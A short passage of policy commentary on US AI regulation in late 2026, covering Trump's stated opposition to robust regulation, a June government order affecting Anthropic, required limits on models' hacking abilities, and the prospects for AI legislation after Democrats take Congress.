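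On 19 November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His government has nevertheless intervened quite forcefully. It ordered the suspension in June, and Platformer reports that it made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. These restrictions came before or soon after release, when they are most useful. But the June order gave Anthropic no standard to meet and no explanation that outsiders could check. A published rule would let developers prepare and make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one.

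Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
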